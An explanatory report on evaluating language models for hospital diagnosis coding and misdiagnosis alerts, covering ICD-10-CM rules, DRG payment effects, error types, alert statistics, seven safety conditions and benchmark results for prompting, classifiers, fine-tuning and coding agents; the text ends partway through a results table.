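# Language models for diagnosis coding and misdiagnosis alerts: what an evaluation must show before use

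## How diagnosis coding and misdiagnosis alerts work

Diagnosis coding translates a patient's medical record into codes from a standard list of diseases. Hospitals in the United States use ICD-10-CM, which has more than 70,000 diagnosis codes and is the American version of the World Health Organization's classification. The codes on a hospital's bill largely determine what an insurer pays for a stay, and governments and researchers use the same codes to count how many people have each disease. A misdiagnosis alert warns a clinician that a diagnosis in the record may be wrong or incomplete.

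Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, can produce either a list of codes or an alert. Both tasks start from the same notes, test results and drug lists, but a model that does well at one may not be ready for the other, because codes and alerts are used quite differently, as in this invented example of a hospital stay.

### From the note to the codes

A 68-year-old woman on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, has repeated diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. A surgeon removes part of her colon. Before the operation, her hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, measures 13.1 grams per deciliter. Two days later it measures 8.9. The surgeon's note that morning reads: "Hgb 8.9 from 13.1, likely dilutional. Repeat in a.m." "Dilutional" means that intravenous fluid has thinned the blood, lowering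 the hemoglobin concentration without much loss of red cells. The repeat measurement is 8.8, and she goes home on the sixth day.

A coder, who has usually never met the patient, then works through the file. *Automated Clinical Coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022) lists the four steps of the British coding standard as analyse, locate, assign and verify. A coder in Scotland's health service handles about 60 cases a day, spending seven to eight minutes on each. Average coding accuracy in the UK was around 83%, and individual studies ranged from 50% to 98%. Coders' errors matter when testing software because many tests use codes that people assigned as the reference standard, the answer key for scoring a tool.

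The operation and the diverticulitis are easy to code, but the hemoglobin is harder. American hospitals must follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), issued by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). A code must be based on a diagnostic statement by the provider, the physician or other practitioner legally accountable for the diagnosis. A coder may not infer a disease from a laboratory value, or code an abnormal result unless the provider has indicated its clinical significance. But if the provider has ordered more tests or treatment because of the result, the coder may ask whether a diagnosis should be added to the record.

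Coders call this question a query. To keep it neutral, the coder would quote the hemoglobin values and the order for a repeat count, and ask the surgeon what condition, if any, they represent. The answer options would include acute blood loss anemia, dilution without anemia, some other cause, and "unable to determine". Offering only anemia would steer the surgeon toward the answer that pays more.

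Suppose the surgeon reviews the chart and answers "acute blood loss anemia". The coder can now add code D62, acute posthemorrhagic anemia, as a secondary diagnosis. A secondary diagnosis must have affected the patient's care by requiring evaluation, treatment, diagnostic procedures, a longer stay, or extra nursing or monitoring. A repeat blood count arguably meets that requirement, so leaving out D62 would be undercoding.

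Small differences in wording can change the code. If the surgeon had written only "blood loss anemia", the stay would get D50.0, a code for anemia from chronic blood loss, according to RapidClaims' coding reference *D62 Acute posthemorrhagic anemia*. If the discharge summary had said "probable acute blood loss anemia", the coder would treat the anemia as established, as the rules for hospital inpatients require. For a clinic visit, however, a "probable" diagnosis gets no code.

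CMS and NCHS treat the provider's statement that a patient has a condition as sufficient for coding it, whatever clinical criteria the provider used. Had the surgeon written "acute blood loss anemia" next to a hemoglobin of 12.5, D62 would still be the correct code, though an insurer's physician might well dispute the diagnosis. Conversely, a coder may not report anemia in a plainly anemic patient if the provider hasn't documented the diagnosis. Coding accuracy is therefore agreement between the codes and the documentation. It doesn't measure whether the doctor was right, which is the question a misdiagnosis alert addresses.

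### From the codes to the payment

Software called a grouper uses the codes to assign the stay to a diagnosis-related group (DRG), which sets the payment. CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* puts one common form of this operation in groups 329 to 331 when the main reason for the stay is a digestive disease. The groups cover the same procedures but differ in the secondary diagnoses. Group 329 requires at least one major complication or comorbidity (MCC), group 330 requires at least one complication or comorbidity (CC), such as D62, and group 331 is for patients with neither.

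Every group has a weight that reflects the estimated relative cost of the hospital resources it uses, as ACDIS's *Q&A*, from the professional association for documentation specialists, explains. Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* price table reproduces the federal weights for fiscal year 2026: 1.6829 for group 331, 2.3972 for group 330 and 4.5965 for group 329. Medicare multiplies the weight by base rates, which for the same year were $6,752.61 for operating costs and $524.15 for capital, according to IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a hospital association's summary. Before adjustments for the individual hospital, then:

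payment ≈ ($6,752.61 + $524.15) × weight

Without D62 the stay brings in about $12,246, and with it about $17,444. The one code is worth roughly $5,200, an increase of 42%, for the same operation and the same six days in bed. (Medicare raised both base rates slightly in October 2026, so the current amounts differ a little.)

The $5,200 depends on what else is in the record. D62 adds nothing if the patient already has another CC, because one is enough for group 330, or if she has an MCC, which puts her in group 329. CMS also lists principal diagnoses that cancel the effect of codes on its CC list; the example assumes that diverticulitis does not cancel D62. The same coding mistake can therefore cost an insurer thousands of dollars or nothing, so counting wrong codes is a poor way to estimate the money involved.

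AI coding tools are used when the coder searches the file. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that scan notes, laboratory results and problem lists, then propose additional billable diagnoses or higher-severity combinations of codes. The report comes from the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, who pay such bills and dispute the recent growth of D62 in maternity claims. In the surgical stay, such a tool would detect the fall from 13.1 to 8.9. Until the surgeon has named a diagnosis, the tool can properly produce only a draft query, because assigning D62 would be a coding error even if the patient has the condition.

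### From the same note to an alert

In a typical design, a new note or test result triggers the alert system. On the second morning after the operation, the trigger is the note the surgeon has just signed. The model receives this note along with the earlier hemoglobin values, vital signs, drug chart and operation report. Its instructions are to identify the recorded explanation, look for findings that fit it badly and consider alternatives.

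The recorded explanation for this patient's low hemoglobin is dilution. But her heart rate has risen from 76 to 104 since the previous evening, and she is receiving a blood thinner to prevent clots. Bleeding would explain both the low hemoglobin and the faster pulse. The system converts this evidence into a score and sends a message only if the score passes a threshold the hospital sets. With a lower threshold, the system catches more errors but interrupts people more often.

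The surgeon then sees a short message in the electronic record: "The fall in hemoglobin is recorded as dilutional, but the heart rate is up and the patient is on a blood thinner. Consider bleeding." The message may block the screen until the surgeon responds, or it may sit in a list. The surgeon can examine the patient, bring the repeat count forward, order a scan, stop the blood thinner, revise the diagnosis or dismiss the message. Timing matters because the system has no explanation to check until someone writes one down, and a few hours later the surgeon may have worked out the problem alone, which would make even an accurate message useless.

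It is hard to say whether this alert was correct. The repeat count was stable at 8.8, so the patient was probably not still bleeding, and a reviewer checking for active bleeding would call the alert a false alarm. But the surgeon later decided that blood loss, rather than dilution, explained the fall in the count, so a reviewer checking whether the original explanation was wrong would call the alert a success. A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that was wrong, missed or late given what could have been known at the time, and careful physicians can disagree about what the surgeon could have known that morning.

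### Who acts, how soon, and who gains

The coder works after discharge and can reread the file, ask a colleague or wait for an answer to a query. The surgeon may act on an alert within minutes, while other patients wait. An evaluation that gives physicians unlimited time to consider each alert therefore leaves out time pressure, which is a large part of the problem.

If someone notices a coding mistake, the hospital can usually correct the claim and the insurer can recover any overpayment, though a false diagnosis may stay in the patient's record and in public statistics for much longer. Acting on a bad alert can cause harm that no later correction can undo, such as a clot that develops after a surgeon stops a patient's blood thinner because of the alert. The absence of an alert can also cause harm if staff come to read it as a sign that nothing is wrong.

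Coding tools and alerts also give hospitals different financial incentives. A hospital earns more when a coding tool finds a missing CC and less when it removes an unsupported one, although removal lowers the risk of trouble in an audit. Wennberg and colleagues cite a vendor that advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent on its coding product. Because hospitals have a financial reason to tolerate wrongly added codes, an evaluation of a coding tool should count these separately from wrongly omitted ones. Alerts mostly benefit the patient, while the hospital pays for the software and the staff time spent on the messages. The more likely failing with alerts is that nobody counts the interruptions.

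### Three levels of autonomy

The same model can be fairly safe or quite risky depending on what happens to a code when nobody acts on it. With *suggestion*, the tool lists D62 as a candidate, and the code reaches the bill only if a coder selects it. With *acceptance by default*, the tool puts D62 on the draft bill, where it stays unless a coder removes it. With *submission without review*, the bill goes to the insurer before anyone has looked at the codes.

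Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 codes, of which 50 are wrong. If coders have to select each code, they might catch 40 of the errors, leaving 10 on the bills. If the codes are already filled in and coders only skim them, they might catch 20, leaving 30. Without review, all 50 end up on the bills. These catch rates are invented. The tool's accuracy is 95% in all three cases, so testing the tool alone would not reveal the difference.

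Alerts have levels equivalent to those for coding. A message is a suggestion. If the system places a blood test in the order list and the test goes ahead unless the surgeon cancels it, that is acceptance by default. A system that changed the diagnosis or stopped a drug on its own would be acting without review. For coding, the higher levels are already in use or being tested. In a fall 2024 survey cited by Wennberg and colleagues, 45% of 43 non-profit hospital respondents were testing or fully deploying what the survey called autonomous coding. It is not clear from that label alone how many bills are sent without anyone reading them.

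### Measuring how often a tool is right

In a hypothetical example, an alert system runs on 1,000 hospital stays. Expert reviewers, whose judgment is the reference standard, find a diagnostic error in 50 of them.

| | Diagnostic error | No diagnostic error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| No alert | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real errors that the system finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 120, or 33%. Computer scientists call the same two quantities *recall* and *precision*, and papers on coding mostly use those names. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

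F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.33 × 0.80 / (0.33 + 0.80) ≈ 0.47

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. But F1 gives missed cases and false alarms equal weight, and a missed hemorrhage is usually worse than an unnecessary alert.

For coding, each unit in the table is a pair of one stay and one possible code. Nearly all pairs are correct non-matches. If a stay has 15 correct codes out of 70,000, a program that suggests nothing is right about 99.98% of the pairs, so researchers report F1 instead of plain accuracy. *Micro-F1* pools all the pairs, so common codes such as those for high blood pressure dominate the score, and a model can score well while failing on most of the rare codes. *Macro-F1* computes a score for each code and averages them, so rare codes count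 as much as common ones.

### How common diagnostic error is

The positive predictive value in the table depends heavily on the rate of 50 errors per 1,000 stays, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. *The Frequency of Diagnostic Errors in Outpatient Care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) combined three earlier studies of medical records and estimated that outpatient diagnostic errors affect about 5% of American adults a year, or 12 million people. It counted missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis, whether or not the patient was harmed.

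Estimates of diagnostic error in hospitals vary widely, depending on which patients the researchers include. *Prevalence of Harmful Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalised Adults* (Gunderson et al., 2020) pooled 22 studies and found a harmful error in about 0.7% of admissions. *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred to Intensive Care* (Auerbach et al., 2024) covered only the patients described in its title. Physicians reviewed 2,428 of these patients' records at 29 American academic hospitals and found an error in 23%.

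If the system's sensitivity and false alarm rate stay as they are in the table, about 6% of alerts would be correct when errors occur in 0.7% of stays, and about 74% when errors occur in 23%. In practice, sensitivity would also change, since errors in very sick patients probably leave different traces in the record than errors in other patients. Even with the same model, a hospital that tested alerts in intensive care and then turned them on in every ward could go from mostly correct alerts to mostly false ones.

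## Which errors cause harm, and the conditions that would rule them out

A wrong diagnosis code can make an insurer pay too much or refuse a claim. It can also put a disease the patient never had in their record, and distort the disease counts that governments compile from hospital data. The type of mistake determines which harm results, and the easiest mistakes to detect tend to do the least damage.

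### Invented and invalid codes

A language model that writes a code from memory can produce a string that has the right format but matches no ICD-10 code. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) gives the example Z99.999W. A code can also be invalid because it is incomplete. CMS and NCHS require every character that a category calls for, so a fracture code without its seventh character is invalid even if the diagnosis is correct.

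Invented codes mostly cause delays. Software can compare each code with the official list before the bill goes out. If the hospital skips this check, the insurer will probably run it and send the claim back. Invented codes nearly vanish when the model has to choose from search results, according to *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025). Valid codes used in the wrong context remain a problem, and checking them against the list does not catch them.

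### Valid codes that the record does not support

*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that mistook a hemoglobin result for hemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and assigned a diabetes code. If a model made the same mistake with the surgical patient whose hemoglobin was 8.9, the result would look plausible, since an A1c of 8.9% would mean poorly controlled diabetes. A hurried coder might not notice the error, because the code exists and the number is in the chart.

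Even after the insurer has recovered any overpayment, other clinicians and other software may still read the false diagnosis in the record.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested how a doubtful diagnosis spreads, using records of 300 American hospital admissions that predated AI-written notes. One language model added a diagnosis found nowhere else in the record to an existing note, worded as an open possibility. Another model then wrote the hospital-course section of the discharge summary. The added diagnosis reappeared in about 25% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main disease, and in 16% when it was not. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 had carried over into the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely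 to prompt needless tests or a change in care. The mechanism is plausible, though the sample is very small.

Nearly all the summaries called the added diagnosis possible. That wording may not keep it off the bill, because American coders treat a diagnosis that is still "possible" at an inpatient's discharge as established. If the physician signed the summary without noticing what the software had added, the insurer could therefore receive it as a confirmed disease. Liu and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

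Whether a code counts as unsupported also depends on how much of the record the reviewer reads. *LearnActCoder* (2026) classified 1,028 mismatches between a coding system's output and the reference codes. About a quarter were apparent documentation gaps, typically because the discharge summary alone did not support the reference code. Some of those codes may have had support elsewhere in the chart, so a reviewer who reads only the summary can't tell which codes are false.

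### Ruled-out and past conditions coded as present

Medical notes often mention diseases the patient does not have, and a language model may code them by mistake. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) gives the constructed example "No evidence of pulmonary embolism on CT scan", to which an older language model assigns the code for pulmonary embolism. The rules forbid coding suspected diseases in clinic notes, but Yuan and colleagues found that models often coded them.

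Coding a past disease as a current one is a known and expensive error even without AI. CMS and NCHS provide separate history codes for conditions that are over but still affect care. A patient who had a stroke in 2019 and visits a doctor in 2026 should get a history code, not the code for an acute stroke.

Unsupported diagnosis codes can cause overpayments in Medicare Advantage, in which Medicare pays private health plans a monthly sum for each member and pays more for members whose codes indicate worse health. *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million*, a May 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined acute stroke codes for 97 members. None of the codes had support in the associated medical records, and from this sample the auditors estimated net overpayments of $462 million for 2021. In 68 cases the record showed only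 a history of stroke, according to ICD10monitor's *Focus on Fraud*. For four patients nobody could locate the record, according to ACDIS's *OIG audit finds unsupported stroke diagnoses may have led to millions*.

The auditors deliberately chose cases in which a physician's claim listed an acute stroke but no hospital record from the same year did. Such cases are suspicious because people with acute strokes usually go to hospital, so the 100% failure rate does not apply to stroke codes in general. In a 2020 audit, HHS OIG had found the same mistake in 580 of 582 cases. The audits did not examine AI tools, but a model trained on past claims can learn this mistake, and a tool that scans charts for billable diagnoses will come across many old strokes.

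### Missed conditions

An omitted code can cost the hospital money, as the D62 example showed. If the code does not affect payment, the omission still makes public statistics less accurate, and few people have a reason to notice.

In *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives*, Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the hospital records of 1.8 million patients in eastern Denmark from 2006 to 2016, using the codes that doctors and secretaries had assigned. They tested it on 270,000 other patients. Staff had coded suicide-related behavior, which includes self-harm without intent to die, in 389 cases. At the usual confidence threshold of 0.5, the model found only 21.3% of them.

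The words that influenced the model's predictions showed why. It had picked out the relevant passages, such as explicit mentions of suicide, but gave the code a low score. The likeliest explanation is that staff had so often left the code out of the training records that the model learned to leave it out too. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.05, the model found 64.5% of the coded cases and flagged 917 more that nobody had coded. The team checked 50 of these at random and judged 86% to be correct. The corrected total follows from these figures:

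917 × 0.86 ≈ 789 uncoded cases

(389 + 789) / 389 ≈ 3.0

The notes contained about three times as many cases as the codes did. The team checked only 50 records, so sampling error alone puts the multiple anywhere from about 2.7 to 3.2. The true number may be higher, because even at the lower threshold the model missed over a third of the cases that staff coded. The data leave out adult psychiatry and are at least ten years old.

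Two of the authors work for Corti, a company that sells coding software. When Corti launched a product called Symphony, it described the result as three times as many suicide attempts (The Next Web, *Corti's new Symphony AI beats OpenAI and Anthropic on medical coding*, 2026). The team's count covered more than attempts, and Symphony is a different system from the one in the study.

Adding all 917 codes automatically would have caused a different harm. At the error rate in the sample, about 130 patients' records would have wrongly listed suicidal behavior or self-harm. The false positives included earlier attempts, ambiguous overdoses and notes stating that the patient had not attempted suicide. Fear of such labels is one reason the codes are missing. Jakobsen, Andersen and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the black box of registration practice for self-harm and suicide attempts*, interviewed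 20 people who work with these codes in Danish emergency departments. Some chose an accident code to avoid labeling a patient wrongly or asking a painful question. Others blamed lack of time or the number of codes. The codes that staff do enter are also unreliable. Jakobsen and colleagues cite a finding that about 30% of registered suicide attempts should count as habitual self-harm.

Suicide attempts are undercoded outside Denmark too. *Impact of Alcohol Intoxication on Mortality and Emergency Department Resource Use*, a study of emergency departments in Alberta, cites a validation in which Canadian codes identified 44.8% of attempts. *Before the Labels* (2026) cites an estimate of 19%. Edin and colleagues argue that poor data can lead to deaths. Suicide by burning charcoal spread through Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan and other places in the early 2000s, and they say health authorities lacked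 the reliable figures they needed to restrict access to the means.

Common diseases also go uncoded. *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* found that 94% of admissions with a type 2 diabetes code in Madrid's public hospitals met the diagnostic criteria, but about one in five admissions that met the criteria had no code. The hospital data therefore understated how common diabetes was, despite the codes' high precision.

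### The wrong level of detail and the wrong main diagnosis

A code that is nearly right can still cause harm. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model may choose I11.0 (hypertensive heart disease with heart failure) instead of I11.9 (the same disease without heart failure). The codes differ by one digit, but I11.0 adds a serious illness to the record and can raise the payment. One model coded pain in the right knee for a patient whose left knee hurt. An insurer may well refuse to pay for treating a left knee if the claim gives a diagnosis for the right one.

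A code can also be too vague. Edin and colleagues looked at 50 patients whom staff had coded as having diabetes of unspecified type, but for whom the model predicted type 1 or type 2. The type was stated explicitly in 37 of the records, but usually only once, deep in a long note. Danish hospitals receive the same payment either way, so the vague codes harm research and statistics.

The principal diagnosis affects the whole bill because it largely determines the stay's family of payment groups. CMS and NCHS define it as the condition "established after study to be chiefly responsible" for the admission. If a man is admitted with pneumonia and has a heart attack on the fourth day, pneumonia remains the principal diagnosis, even though the heart attack may be more serious and use more of the hospital's resources. A tool that lists the heart attack first puts the stay in the wrong payment group,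 and the statistics wrongly count it as a heart attack admission.

For most conditions, American hospitals must also record whether the patient had the condition on admission. If the tool wrongly marks a heart attack that happened in the hospital as present on admission, a complication of the stay looks like an illness the patient arrived with. Occasionally two diagnoses equally meet the definition of principal diagnosis, and the rules then generally allow either to be listed first. A hospital may choose the one that pays more, and a test that accepts only one answer would wrongly count the other as an error.

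### Pricing errors that cancel and pricing errors that add up

An accuracy score does not show who gains from the mistakes. In a hypothetical example, two coding tools each process 1,000 hospital stays and misprice 100 of them by $3,000 apiece.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Stays priced too high | 50 | 90 |
| Stays priced too low | 50 | 10 |
| Total overpaid | $150,000 | $270,000 |
| Total underpaid | $150,000 | $30,000 |
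| Net overpayment | $0 | $240,000 |

Both tools price 90% of stays correctly, but Tool B costs insurers an extra $240 per stay on average. Tool A's 100 wrong bills still need correcting, and some of the affected patients have false or missing diagnoses in their records.

Human review can introduce a bias that the tool did not have. Suppose coders check Tool A's codes and look hardest for lost revenue. They fix 40 of the 50 underpriced stays but only 10 of the 50 overpriced ones. Accuracy improves, because the number of mispriced stays falls from 100 to 50, but the net overpayment rises from zero to $90,000, because 40 overpriced stays remain and only 10 underpriced ones.

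### How alerts cause harm

An alert's effect depends on how the clinician responds to it. A surgeon who receives a false alarm about bleeding may dismiss it in a few seconds. The main harm is then alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after receiving too many unhelpful ones. The surgeon may later dismiss a correct alert just as quickly, harming another patient. If the surgeon acts on the false alarm, the harm falls on the current patient, perhaps through a needless scan or an interrupted treatment.

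An alert may lead a clinician to drop a correct diagnosis. Suppose a doctor has correctly diagnosed a clot in the lung, and an alert suggests pneumonia. If the doctor accepts the alert, the patient loses the blood thinner and gets an antibiotic that does no good. A hospital that judged alerts by how often doctors accept them would count this as a success.

If the system fails to flag a misdiagnosis, the patient is no worse off than before the hospital bought it, provided that clinicians stay as watchful as they were. An alert that comes too late has the same effect as no alert, except that it also interrupts the clinician. Late alerts are easy to overlook in a test on completed records, because the software may use a result that came back hours after the doctor had to decide.

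The balance of benefit and harm, like the share of correct alerts, depends on how common diagnostic errors are. In a second invented example, an alert system checks 10,000 visits. It detects 80% of errors and raises no alert in 90% of visits without an error (its specificity).

| | Errors in 5% of visits | Errors in 1% of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with an error | 500 | 100 |
| True alerts | 400 | 80 |
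| Missed errors | 100 | 20 |
| False alerts | 950 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 7% |

A low share of correct alerts does not by itself make the system harmful. A smoke detector that usually reacts to toast may still be worth having. What matters is how much good an average true alert does compared with the harm of an average false one. The system does more good than harm only if

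benefit of a true alert / harm of a false alert > false alerts / true alerts

The right-hand side is 950/400, or about 2.4, when 5% of visits have errors, and 990/80, or about 12.4, when 1% do. The average benefit has to include true alerts that doctors ignore or receive too late, which bring no benefit. These alone can put an alert system that performs well in testing below the threshold.

The absence of an alert also affects doctors' decisions. When errors occur in 5% of visits, the system gives no alert in 8,650 visits, and 100 of those contain an error. The chance of an error when there is no alert is therefore about 1.2%, down from 5%, so doctors have some reason to be reassured. But this is an average, and the absence of an alert means very little for the errors that the system is bad at detecting. Suppose doctors would have corrected 50 of the 100 missed errors unaided, and now correct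 only 30 because no alert appeared. The 20 additional uncorrected errors are a harm caused by the system.

### Seven safety conditions

A safety condition is a statement about the tool in use that must be true for deployment to be acceptable. Conditions 1 and 2 apply to coding tools, conditions 3 and 4 apply to alerts, and conditions 5 to 7 apply to both.

1. The codes are complete, supported by the record and allowed by the rules. A code can be true and still break the rules. Yuan and colleagues mention a model that coded difficulty walking for a patient whose displaced spinal disc, already coded, fully explained it.

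2. Coding errors do not lean towards higher payment. This concerns errors only. A tool that finds real conditions coders used to miss will raise payments legitimately, so the comparison has to be with what the records support, not with last year's bills.

3. Alerts find enough of the serious misdiagnoses, counted among all patients. Reviewers who examine only the alerts in the 5% example would see 400 successes and 950 false alarms, and would never learn of the 100 missed errors. They also need to review visits in which the system stayed silent. The word "serious" matters because a system could reach 80% by catching mostly trivial errors.

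4. Acting on alerts does more good than harm. The count has to include right diagnoses that clinicians gave up and errors they overlooked because no alert appeared.

5. Reviewers catch the tool's errors in practice. Yuan and colleagues consider too many codes preferable to too few, since a coder can delete an extra code more easily than spot an absent one. That is reasonable if coders really do delete the extras. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, may stop them.

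6. All of this holds across patient groups, sites and rare conditions. A good average can hide a complete failure on uncommon diseases: the Danish model never predicted about a fifth of the codes, mostly rare ones. Yuan and colleagues also found that a model trained on hospital inpatients did poorly on clinic notes.

7. It all still holds after the model, the codes or the documentation change. The American code list changes every year. The October 2026 update added 190 codes and removed 30, according to Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide*, so a model that relied on the previous list could propose codes that no longer exist. Notes are changing as well. Corti's technology chief, in Fierce Healthcare's *Corti releases agentic model for medical coding, says it outperforms OpenAI, Anthropic*, said that software which drafts notes from recorded visits is making them longer, leaving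 more conditions for coders to miss. When Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written summaries into patient records, later AI summaries became slightly less accurate than they did after the insertion of the same amount of copied human text. A tool that passed its tests on last year's notes may therefore perform worse on this year's, even if nobody has touched the tool.

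## Tests of coding accuracy on past records

The easiest way to test a coding tool is to run it on hospital stays that people have already coded. The tool reads the notes and lists codes, and a program compares its list with the existing one. The tool's mistakes harm nobody, and researchers can repeat the test on thousands of stays whenever the tool changes.

One of the best-known early tests used no patient records. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders* (2024), Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues gave language models the description of a code and asked for the code. This mainly tests memory. Coders can look up the 70,000 codes instead of memorizing them, and a model that recalled every code could still overlook anemia in a surgeon's note.

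Later studies start from the notes, and most use MIMIC, a research collection of anonymized records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*, counted about 122,000 stays in MIMIC-IV with a discharge summary and only ICD-10 codes. In their sample, the average stay had 13.2 diagnosis codes. Because so many groups use these notes, their results allow a fairly good comparison of the main designs.

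### Prompting a model

With prompting, a researcher gives the model instructions and a discharge summary, and the model writes the codes from memory. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* with two small open models of 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Some prompts contained only instructions. Others also included three similar hospital stays with their codes, a request for brief reasoning before the answer, or both.

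On the full MIMIC-IV code set, the best combination reached a micro-F1 of 3.0%. Its recall was 1.6% and its precision was 24.2%, so the model proposed very few codes and most were wrong. Formatting caused part of the failure, since codes outside the required markers were not counted as correct.

Large models do far better. *Symphony for Medical Coding* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with only a prompt. The notes came from MDACE, a set of 302 intensive care stays from MIMIC that professional coders recoded. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a current commercial model would perform in a hospital.

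The wording of the prompt also affects scores. On clinic notes, Yuan and colleagues raised the score of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, from 39.8% to 55.6% by adding detailed instructions and asking for step-by-step reasoning. The same changes lowered the score of the smaller Claude Haiku 3 from 41.6% to 27.2%. A hospital that replaces its model but keeps a prompt tuned for the old one could make its coding worse.

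### Training a classifier

Instead of writing text, a classifier gives every code on a fixed list a score between 0 and 1 and reports the codes that score above a threshold. The usual baseline is PLM-ICD, a 2022 classifier built on an older and much smaller kind of language model. That model can process only about 512 word fragments at a time, so PLM-ICD cuts the note into short pieces. It then converts the words into numbers. For each code, it has learned which words to weight most heavily, and it combines the weighted numbers into the score.

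Wang and colleagues retrained PLM-ICD on the notes they had used for their own models. It reached a micro-F1 of 59.6% on the full code set, with 62.4% precision and 57.0% recall. At those rates, for a stay with 13 correct codes, PLM-ICD would find about seven, miss about six and add four or five that the hospital did not assign.

The main weakness of this design is its fixed list of codes. A classifier can assign only codes it saw in training, and the codes in MIMIC make up about a tenth of ICD-10-CM (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025, *Code Like Humans*). When new codes take effect each October, there are no coded records yet from which the classifier could learn them.

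### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning adjusts a general language model for one task. In the supervised stage, Wang and colleagues trained their models on discharge summaries paired with the hospital's codes, which made the models more likely to produce those codes. The micro-F1 of the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 3.0% to 52.0%.

Supervised training teaches a model to copy a code list piece by piece, whereas the test scores the finished list. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high reward, deals with this mismatch. For each note the model writes eight lists. A program calculates the F1 of each list against the hospital's codes and uses it as the reward. It then compares each reward with the others in the group:

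advantage of a list = (its reward − average reward of the eight lists) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

Training makes lists with a positive advantage more likely and lists with a negative advantage less likely, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting version. This raised the score from 52.0% to 58.6%. A further training stage, which showed the model codes it had previously missed, raised the score to 58.7%, just below the older classifier's.

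Singh and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought no benefit over additional supervised training on the same notes. This conflicts less with Wang and colleagues' results than it seems to, because Singh and colleagues tried reinforcement learning only on the 50 most common codes, where Wang and colleagues had gained just 0.6 points with it. Wang and colleagues gained 6.6 points on the full code set, but their comparison model had stopped after the supervised stage, so the extra training may account for some of that gain.

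Using F1 as the reward is a problem for billing because a list with many false codes can score as well as a list with few. Suppose a stay has ten correct codes. A list of five codes with four correct and a list of 20 codes with eight correct both have an F1 of 53%. Training would reward them equally, although the first list has one false code and the second has 12.

Rare codes remain difficult for all these models. Macro-F1, which gives each code equal weight, was 23.7% for PLM-ICD and 21.2% for the best fine-tuned model. Both scores would probably be lower if the test had included codes with fewer than ten training examples. Macro-F1 is also unstable because, as Edin and colleagues point out, a single case can move a rare code's score from 0 to 100%. But the gap between 59% and 21% is too wide to be due to chance.

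### Searching the official index and guidelines

An agent is a language model that works in steps and can use software tools along the way. Motzfeldt and colleagues, who work at Corti and two Danish universities, based theirs on the four-step British coding standard:

1. The model copies out passages of the note that may justify a code.
2. For each passage, software retrieves the ten most similar terms from the official alphabetical index, and the model picks the best. Sepsis, for example, leads to one code if the cause is anthrax and to another if it follows an operation.
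3. The model reads the guidelines for the relevant chapter of the classification and narrows the candidates to specific codes.
4. It applies the remaining rules, such as which codes exclude each other and which must come first.

On MDACE, the candidates after the first step led to 62% of the correct codes, but only 6% of the candidates were correct. After the fourth step, recall was 47% and precision was 40%. The agent's micro-F1 was 43%, below PLM-ICD's 48%, but its macro-F1 was slightly higher. Each system produced an entirely correct list in only about 2% of cases, which matters to hospitals that plan to submit bills without review.

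The system, whose code is public under the name CodeSeeker, has improved with newer language models. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran it with Claude Opus 4.6 and compared it with the PLM-ICD classifier and with a freer agent, also running on Opus 4.6, that could choose when to search the index, open the official entry for a code or consult the guidelines. They used 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries chosen to represent rare codes well, and another 153 that contained injury or external cause codes. They counted a code as rare if it appeared at most 100 times in the classifier's training data, and as common if it appeared more than 1,000 times.

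| Micro-F1 | Rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All codes** | | | |
| PLM-ICD | 22.7% | 47.1% | 65.6% |
| CodeSeeker | 56.0% | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| Freer agent | 35.4% | 42.5% | 57.7% |
| **Injury and external cause codes** | | | |
| PLM-ICD | 25.6% | 37.5% | 43.5% |
| CodeSeeker | 1.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Freer agent | 27.6% | 36.3% | 28.0% |

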